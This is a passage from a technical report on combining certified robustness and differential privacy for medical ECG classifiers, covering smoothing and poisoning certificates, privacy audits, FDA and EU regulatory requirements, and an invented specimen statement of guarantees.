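| DP only | 98.1%, 88.3% | 85.9%, 53.2% | 89.7%, 3.3% |
| DP with noisy copies | 98.1%, 95.7% | 84.8%, 75.8% | 87.6%, 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about two points. A few copies per image worked about as well as many. The table doesn't show how much DP itself lowers certified accuracy, because the networks without DP weren't trained on noisy copies. The CIFAR-10 network also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

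Earlier methods, such as *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019), were more complicated than Wu and colleagues' method, which reached up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 at the same privacy budget. But a radius of 0.25 would allow a change of only about 0.2 microvolts per reading in the ECG in the running example.

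### Does one property damage the other?

The evidence on whether private training makes models less robust is mixed. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) concludes that it tends to, because clipping and noise slow training and leave less smooth boundaries between classes. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: the noise can change the features a small network learns. However, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Bu showing that private models can also be robust. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DP alone raised certified accuracy on digits but lowered it on clothing and photographs.

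An average may again hide the patients at most risk. Wu and colleagues found that after private training, small changes to an image changed the error only a little for some digits and a great deal for others. They suspect that clipping stops the network from learning rare examples properly. If ECG models behave the same way, patients with rare rhythms could get less accurate and less stable predictions.

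The evidence that robust training can weaken privacy is more consistent. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that all six robust training methods it tested made membership inference easier. These methods make a model stable in a region around each training record, which can give each record more influence. An attacker can then check whether the model is unusually stable around a particular patient's ECG. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) treats this leak as a form of overfitting and examines how it depends on the amount of training data and the size of the input changes.

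A DP guarantee still limits what attackers can learn, however the model trains, if the program clips each patient's total contribution. But actual leakage could move closer to that limit, so a hospital that accepts a large ε because attacks on its model have failed should repeat those attacks after robust training.

Defending against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct typical training inputs, creates a similar conflict. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found that recent defences work by making models rely on features that tiny input changes can disrupt.

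### Certificates against poisoned training data

An attacker could also tamper with the hospital's training data, for example by relabelling atrial fibrillation ECGs as normal. A poisoning certificate guarantees that a prediction would be the same even if up to a stated number of training records were different.

DP can provide such a certificate because it limits the influence of every record, including a malicious one. Suppose the hospital trains many models with patient-level DP, each with fresh noise, and takes a vote. If each training run has privacy level μ and the winning answer's true vote share is at least p, the answer survives the addition or removal of k patients when

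k < Φ⁻¹(p)/μ.

This is the smoothing formula with 1/μ in place of σ. At ε = 1, where μ is about 0.27, a vote share of 0.99 gives a certificate that covers eight added or removed patients. Altering a patient's data counts as one removal and one addition, so the certificate covers four patients with altered data. At ε = 8, the same vote share covers one added or removed patient and none with altered data.

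But establishing a vote share of 0.99 takes about 1,000 models, and each one uses some of the privacy budget. If the hospital publishes answers based on all of them, it gets a useful poisoning certificate, but the combined μ is 0.27 × √1,000, or about 8.5, which offers almost no privacy.

A backdoor attack alters both the training data and the recording to be classified. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies against both changes at once by combining the privacy curves of the training and the smoothing. If both curves are Gaussian, a change of length ρ to the recording is safe when

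(kμ)² + (ρ/σ)² < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

With the numbers above and σ = 0.25, allowing for two altered patients lowers the recording's certified radius only from 0.58 to 0.52. The paper tests its method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Deep Partition Aggregation needs no DP. A hospital could split its patients into 100 groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote. Altering one patient's data can change only one vote, provided the patient's group doesn't depend on the altered data. If 80 models predict "atrial fibrillation" and 20 predict "flutter", then altering 29 patients' data still leaves a majority of at least 51 to 49. But each model trains on only 1% of the patients, so many of the models may get no examples of a rare rhythm.

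Splitting the data doesn't make it private, because each model can still memorise data from the patients it was trained on. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes an established method, PATE, that adds noise to the models' vote and trains a new model on the noisy answers. The new model can have a DP guarantee.

### Bounding every possible training run

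*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model by calculating a range for each weight that contains every value the altered data could have produced.

Suppose each batch contains 1,000 ECGs and the program clips every number in a gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing one ECG can change each number in the average gradient by at most 0.002, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each weight can move by at most 0.0002 in the first step. Later gradients depend on these uncertain weights, so the program has to bound the gradients too, and the ranges of possible weights grow. At the end, a verifier checks whether every set of weights within the ranges gives the same answer.

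This usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the bounds become loose with small batches, many passes over the data or more than two classes. On MNIST with altered labels, it took seconds, while voting with 3,000 models took about 20 hours. However, voting gave stronger guarantees in every test.

Sosnin and colleagues also tested a small network on retinal scans. They pretrained it without drusen, deposits under the retina that formed the rarest class. They then fine-tuned only its final layer to separate normal from abnormal scans, with 3,000 drusen scans in each batch of 6,000. Their results depend on what the attacker can change:

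| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | At least 600 altered scans per batch before the guaranteed accuracy falls to that of the pretrained model |
| Pixel changes above 0.02 | About 500 altered scans are enough to push the guaranteed accuracy below that of the pretrained model |
| Pixel changes at the time of use, with no poisoning | A change of 0.009 reduces certified accuracy to below 50% |

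The limit for the whole training set is still about 600 wrong labels, since an attacker could put them all in one batch. The limit also counts scans, not patients. A similar certificate might work for a classifier on top of a frozen ECG encoder, but it wouldn't cover poisoned data in the encoder's pretraining.

A poisoning certificate can also provide privacy. If replacing any 20 training records can't change an answer, the answer reveals very little about any one record, so the hospital can release it with less noise. At ε = 2, the standard method sets the noise as if one record could change the output by 1, while Sosnin and colleagues' method would use e^(−20/3), or about 0.0013. In tests that included the retinal scans, their method kept accuracy almost unchanged at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

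This protects the released answers but not the weights, and each new answer uses more of the privacy budget. Ghitu and Wicker extended the approach to private training. For small values of ε, their method beat DP-SGD on MNIST and film reviews under matched settings, but it works for fewer kinds of model.

### Can a robustness certificate hide the patient's data?

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using robustness certificates to protect the person whose data the model is analysing. If every recording within a certified radius gets the same answer, someone who sees only that answer can't tell which of those recordings produced it. If the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, an observer choosing between two such recordings guesses correctly at most 50.05% of the time.

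One experiment used 100,000 medical insurance records to test whether smoothing protects privacy. The attacker knew everything about a person except their age and saw that the model had classified them as high-risk. Without smoothing, the ages consistent with that classification spanned a median of 23.5 years. Smoothing widened the median range to 30.0 years but reduced accuracy from 100% to 84.2%.

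In a second test, smoothing cut the success rate of a model inversion attack on a face classifier from 73% to 4%, or to 21% at a setting that kept 98.4% accuracy. These results are empirical, because the classifier returned an answer for every image without checking that the answer had a certificate. Jin and colleagues also report a better trade-off than DP-SGD, but they ran DP-SGD with ε above three million, so the comparison is weak evidence about training with a meaningful privacy guarantee.

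For ECGs, the protection would be very weak, because two patients' recordings would almost always differ by far more than current certified radii. It also doesn't hide the diagnosis or keep the ECG from the vendor. It gives no guarantee about who was in the training data, and it doesn't stop someone from copying the model by collecting many of its answers. Jin and colleagues suggest combining their method with DP training but leave that to future work.

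### A joint test on ECGs

The joint training experiments all used images, not body signals. No ECG or EEG foundation model appears to have a smoothing certificate or private pretraining, so none appears to have both guarantees. Smaller ECG networks have had one guarantee or the other, such as Baninajjar and colleagues' verified networks and Knolle and colleagues' private ones.

Adding noisy copies of each ECG to Knolle and colleagues' training would be a practical first experiment. Their private models took less than three GPU-hours each, and four noisy copies per ECG would raise that to perhaps 15. Averaging the gradients from all of a patient's copies before clipping would keep the patient-level guarantee.

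The copies could contain random baseline drifts instead of noise in every reading. Smoothing with the same drifts could then certify the model against drifts of about a millivolt, which would be far more useful to a hospital than a guarantee against changes of a fraction of a microvolt per reading.

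## What do regulators ask for, and what could they reasonably require?

US and European regulators ask developers of medical AI to test and describe their models. None of the main regulatory texts requires a mathematical proof of robustness or privacy, and no authorised medical device appears to have relied on one. Regulators could already require vendors to state what they have proved, what they have only tested, and what they have neither proved nor tested. They could reasonably require full robustness proofs only for small models.

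### An ECG classifier that reached the market

Viz HCM is a useful comparison for the running example. The software reads a 12-lead ECG and flags signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed it as a new type of device and set out the evidence in *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*.

Viz.ai developed the software on 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 patients and tested it on 3,196 others from three Massachusetts hospitals. The software detected the condition in 68.4% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 99.1% of the rest. Because the condition is rare, only about one in seven patients flagged in ordinary use would have it.

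The software's sensitivity was 75.0% in men and 61.2% in women, and it was 73.9% at one hospital and 57.5% at another. Only 31 Black patients in the test had the condition, so the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be from 46.9% to 79.0%.

FDA's special controls bind all AI software that flags possible heart conditions. Developers must test on real-world data from at least three sites that supplied no training data, and report results by patient group and ECG equipment. They must also describe how the software checks signal quality, and warn users not to treat the absence of an alert as proof of health. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the classification has applied since August 2023 and that FDA issued the final order in September 2026.

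One special control comes close to a robustness requirement, because developers must supply data "to demonstrate the consistency of the output over the full range of inputs". Only a proof could literally do that, but FDA accepts test results. In the Viz HCM study, the reviewers removed ECGs with a corrupt lead, so the published accuracy doesn't show how accurate the device is when an electrode fails. None of the special controls covers what the model reveals about the patients in its training data.

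This device type excludes arrhythmia detection, so the hospital's atrial fibrillation classifier would need a different classification.

### The American texts

FDA's broadest guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise it by the end of September 2027. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal requirements.

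In the draft, FDA recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as appropriate to the risk. For an ECG, these changes would presumably include baseline drift and loose electrodes, but FDA lets the developer decide how large the tested changes should be and what counts as a pass. A developer that starts from a pretrained model should name the pretraining dataset and explain how it obtained the model. It should also record any differences between the tested and released versions. A robustness certificate needs the same record because it covers only one set of weights.

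Developers can also get future updates agreed in advance with FDA through a predetermined change control plan. FDA announced its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (FDA, 2024). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the version reissued in August 2025 lets a manufacturer make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The plan must describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. In June 2026, FDA issued an order creating a device class for imaging software that comes with such a plan (FDA, 2026).

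Certificates would fit naturally into these plans. A vendor could commit to rerunning the robustness certification after every update and to capping the total privacy budget. Suppose the cap is ε = 4 at δ = 0.00001, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.92. If each version has a μ of 0.50, the vendor could release three versions trained on the same patients (0.50 × √3 = 0.87) before it needed new data or FDA's agreement.

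FDA's cybersecurity guidance, finalized in 2023 and later revised, recommends threat modelling and penetration tests. US law also requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to list their software components and plan for new vulnerabilities. These measures help protect against theft and tampering, but they don't limit what someone with access to a model's weights could learn about the training data.

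HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, record numbers and most dates, and must not know of any way to identify someone from the remaining data. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents why.

HIPAA allows data to be de-identified either by removing the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list or by relying on an expert's reasoned judgement. The Safe Harbor list includes biometric identifiers but doesn't mention ECG waveforms, although these can identify people. Both routes apply to data, not to models trained on it. An expert could use a differential privacy guarantee as evidence, but HIPAA doesn't require one.

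### The European texts

The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing.

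Article 15 of the EU AI Act names most of the attacks that a certificate could address, but it doesn't specify how much protection is enough, and a developer could comply by testing, without a certificate. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues) concludes that the Act has too little detail to guide developers on specific medical applications.

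Under the 2024 text, these articles apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these articles would no longer apply to them directly. Developers should check the consolidated law before relying on any of these dates.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and developers to verify and validate it according to the state of the art. The regulation doesn't name any method, but if certificates became routine for small ECG models, "state of the art" might eventually cover them.

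On privacy, the European Data Protection Board comes closest to asking for an audit. Its December 2024 Opinion 28/2024 advised national authorities that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To call it anonymous, the developer has to show an insignificant chance that training patients' data could be extracted from the model or obtained through queries. Relevant evidence includes differential privacy and tests against membership inference and reconstruction. The opinion doesn't set an ε or settle how to treat a model that protects most patients but exposes a few.

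NIST's final guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims, SP 800-226, are voluntary. Evaluators who follow them consider ε and the privacy unit first, then whether the software is correct and the original data is secure.

| Text | Status | Proof, test or description? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, 2025 | Tests and descriptions |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, reissued in 2025 | A description of changes and a plan for testing them |
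| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, 2023, revised since | Tests and descriptions |
| HIPAA de-identification | In force | A checklist or a documented expert judgement |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law since 2024; date for devices in flux | Appropriate measures, backed by documents and tests |
| Medical Device Regulation | In force | Verification and validation, with no set method |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Adopted in 2024 | Documents and attack tests; DP counts as evidence |
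| NIST SP 800-226 | Final, 2025, voluntary | Advice on judging a proof that a vendor offers |

### What aviation does differently

Aviation authorities have accepted formal proofs for conventional flight software for more than a decade. A 2011 standard, DO-333, explains how a developer can replace some tests with proofs.

Neural networks are harder to fit into this system. In a joint study published in 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Like an ECG classifier, the network works on sensor readings taken over time. They looked at whether small input changes could move the estimate too far, and whether the estimate could rise when the signs of damage got worse.

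The second property is a good template for medicine because it comes from knowledge of the task. An ECG equivalent might be that raising the ST segment in certain leads, within a stated range, never lowers the model's predicted probability of a heart attack. Cardiologists could probably supply a few rules like this, though not enough to define a correct diagnosis.

The study was research, not an approval of a network for flight. In the report on the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems but describe neural network verification as an open problem. Aviation's experience therefore supports starting with small, narrow networks, but it doesn't show that proofs are practical for large pretrained encoders.

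### Robustness specifications for each task

Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, reported for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. This is weak evidence because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites, and 5.9% had results on deliberately shifted data.

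One proposal is that each task should have a robustness specification, a list of the situations in which the model must keep working. For software that drafts MRI reports, the example list includes scans from the four largest scanner makers, common imaging artefacts and images that aren't MRI scans. The software may refuse a scan if the quality is too low.

They contrast this with the usual research test, which looks for failures within a fixed mathematical distance of the input. They point out that the examples this test finds may not resemble real clinical data. The ECG results support this point, since ordinary breathing moved a recording about 150 times further than the distance covered by the smoothing certificate.

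An ECG specification could list baseline drift, muscle noise, mains hum, swapped electrodes, missing leads, pacemakers and the makes of machine in use. Robustness to some of these could then be certified. For example, a hospital can test every combination of missing leads, and randomized smoothing can cover drifts of a known shape.

The proposal still needs numbers. "Common imaging artifacts" could mean a faint blur or an unreadable scan, and the examples include no passing scores. Xian and colleagues want the research community to agree on the specifications. This seems sensible, because a vendor that wrote its own could leave out the situations its model handles badly.

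### Measuring each patient's exposure before release

A regulator could ask for an equally specific privacy test. The developer should measure each patient's exposure separately, because an average can hide highly exposed patients.

The 200-model comparison that Knolle and colleagues used to study memorisation bias would work as a check before release. For each patient, the developer measures, in standard deviations, the gap between the average scores of models trained with and without that patient's data. If the scores are roughly normal, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could detect the patient's presence in the training data about 14% of the time at a gap of 2 and about 82% of the time at a gap of 4. With 100 models in each group, chance moves a small gap by only about 0.14, so the test would easily identify patients with gaps this large.

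Training 200 models would take about 500 GPU-hours if each were as small as the private networks that Knolle and colleagues trained on ECGs. Training 200 classifiers on a frozen encoder would take far less. Pretraining a large encoder 200 times isn't realistic, so the developer would have to test fewer models or a smaller copy.

The test gives a lower limit on exposure, because a better attack might find a larger gap. If the developer deletes the most exposed patients' records and retrains, the new model could expose different people, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

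### A specimen statement of guarantees

The statement below is for the hospital's arrhythmia classifier. The vendor pretrained the encoder without differential privacy, and the hospital used differential privacy to train a linear classifier on top. The results are invented, but each guarantee uses an existing method.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.1, with a digital fingerprint of the weights and preprocessing code |
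| Recordings | Ten-second, 12-lead ECGs at 500 readings a second, from two listed machines |
| Perturbation set | Any mix of the listed slow drifts up to 0.5 mV in total, a shift of the whole recording by up to 20 ms, and the loss of any one lead, alone or together |
| Confidence | 99.9% for each ECG's certificate |
| Accuracy on 2,000 new patients | 92% correct, 5% wrong, 3% abstentions |
| Certified accuracy | 81% overall; 74% for atrial fibrillation |
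| Tested without a guarantee | Muscle noise of 0.02 mV: 89% correct. Swapped arm electrodes: 71% correct |
| Outside the guarantee | Other machines, deliberate attacks, and any fault not listed above |
| Coverage of diagnosis sets (target 90%) | 91% without a pacemaker, 89% with one, 90% over age 80 |
| Privacy unit | One patient, with all of that patient's linked recordings |
| Privacy budget | ε = 2 at δ = 0.00001 (μ = 0.50), for all released versions together |
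| Training covered | The classifier, trained on 20,000 hospital patients |
| Training not covered | The encoder's 1.8 million pretraining patients, and the patients used for calibration |
| Privacy audit | 130 of 200 guesses correct, so ε is at least 0.3 with 95% confidence |
| Who checked | A test laboratory reran the certificates; a zero-knowledge proof covers the classifier's training; the hospital linked the patient records |
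| Expiry | Any change to the weights, preprocessing or listed machines |

The robustness guarantee combines two methods. The first covers every combination of time shift and lead loss. Shifting the ECG by whole readings, up to 20 milliseconds in either direction, gives 21 versions, and the leads have 13 possible states (all working, or one of twelve lost), for a total of 273 versions of each ECG. The second adds random drifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 millivolts to 1,000 copies of each version and counts the votes.

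The certificate is valid only if all 273 results are right, so each can have only 1/273 of the permitted 0.1% chance of error. Even at this stricter level, 900 matching votes out of 1,000 are enough to certify a drift of 0.5 millivolts. At the speed assumed earlier, one GPU takes about five minutes to do all 273,000 runs. The emergency doctor would get the answer within about a second and the certificate a few minutes later.

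Under the privacy budget, an attack that wrongly flags one in 1,000 outsiders as training patients can correctly flag at most about five in 1,000 of the hospital's actual training patients. The audit result is consistent with ε = 2, but the zero-knowledge proof is stronger evidence for that value.

The lines about what isn't covered may be the most useful to a buyer, because without them a vendor could advertise "differentially private training" and let people assume that it also protected the 1.8 million pretraining patients.

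### What regulators could require now

| When | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Now, for models of any size | A fingerprint of the approved version; tests against an agreed specification; exhaustive tests of lost leads and timing shifts; coverage and accuracy by patient group; the privacy unit, budget and stages covered, even if the answer is "none"; an attack test for each patient in the fine-tuning data |
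| Now, for small models only | A proof of stability when every reading can change slightly; patient-level privacy for all training stages; a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run |
| Not yet | A proof that a large pretrained encoder tolerates realistic noise in every reading; patient-level private pretraining of such an encoder with little loss of accuracy; a guarantee for new hospitals and machines; a proof that one patient's diagnosis is correct |

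What counts as small depends on the method. Verified ECG networks have had tens of thousands of parameters, while zero-knowledge proofs of private training have covered models with up to 11 million.

Drift certificates based on smoothing are a borderline case. Any vendor could attempt them, but nobody appears to have published one for an ECG foundation model. A regulator could ask vendors to report certified accuracy under drift, and wait to set a pass mark until it has seen several results.

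A hospital with only 30 pacemaker patients can calibrate a threshold for them, but actual coverage for that group could differ noticeably from 90%. The statement should therefore give the number of patients each figure is based on.

The requirements should also depend on how the hospital uses the model. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA (2026) asks how to regulate devices based on generative AI. It proposes to consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). FDA seems not to have authorised any generative device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes, but the same two factors make sense for an ECG classifier. A monitor that triggers treatment without a doctor needs stronger evidence than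 software that suggests which ECGs a cardiologist should read first.

### Could certificates do harm?

Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates create false confidence. A busy doctor might read "certified" as "correct", although 5% of the answers in the specimen are wrong and some of those could still have a robustness certificate.

Clear wording should help, and a regulator can test whether it does. For Viz HCM, FDA reviewed a study of 16 clinical users, all of whom showed they understood the alert and wouldn't use it to make a diagnosis. A vendor could show clinicians the statement of guarantees and ask what it means for a noisy ECG or a new machine. If many answer wrongly, the vendor should rewrite the statement or keep it for the hospital's technical staff.

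The objection about accuracy is stronger. If privacy protections reduced a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the classifier would miss 50 more of every 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation. Some of them could have strokes, while the privacy gain might be small if few attackers are interested. Mohammadi and colleagues found that differential privacy can preserve performance on well-structured imaging tasks, but that strict privacy budgets often reduce it severely, especially with complex or under-represented types of data. Certified training for robustness has also reduced image classifiers' accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

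This is a good argument against requiring a universal ε or a minimum certified radius, but a much weaker one against requiring vendors to publish the results they have, because exhaustive tests of missing leads and privacy audits don't change the model. Where a vendor does use differential privacy, the regulator should compare accuracy for the worst-off patient group with and without it. If the loss in accuracy is large, restricting access to the weights may be better for patients than adding more noise.

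A third objection is that these requirements favour large firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and many other businesses, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It has an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable.

Computing costs are probably a minor part of the problem, since one GPU can certify hundreds of ECGs in a few hours. Data is a bigger obstacle, because a company with two million patients can offer the same ε with much less loss of accuracy than one with 20,000. A strict privacy requirement would give the larger company an advantage.

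Regulators could reduce the burden on small developers by funding shared test recordings and open certification software. A public encoder with patient-level private pretraining would help them even more. Requirements for robustness proofs might favour small developers, because small models are easier to verify.

### How a clinician should read the statement

The doctor treating the patient with palpitations should first check whether the certificate applies to this ECG. The certificate must list the machine, and its perturbation set must include the faults visible in the trace. A wandering baseline and one lost lead are covered. If the trace also shows heavy muscle noise, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the doctor can rely only on the test results.

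If the certificate applies, the doctor can be fairly sure that drift, a small timing shift or one lost lead didn't cause the answer, but the answer could still be wrong for another reason. The set of possible diagnoses is more useful at this point. Here it contains atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, so the doctor should look for the features that separate them.

An abstention or a missing certificate is a reason to fix the electrodes and record the ECG again. It isn't evidence that the patient is ill or well. If the second recording has no certificate either, a cardiologist should read it without relying on the model.

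The privacy lines matter when the hospital asks to add this ECG to its training data. The doctor can tell the patient that the finished classifier will reveal very little about whether they took part. That promise doesn't cover theft of the original recordings or other models the hospital might later train on them.
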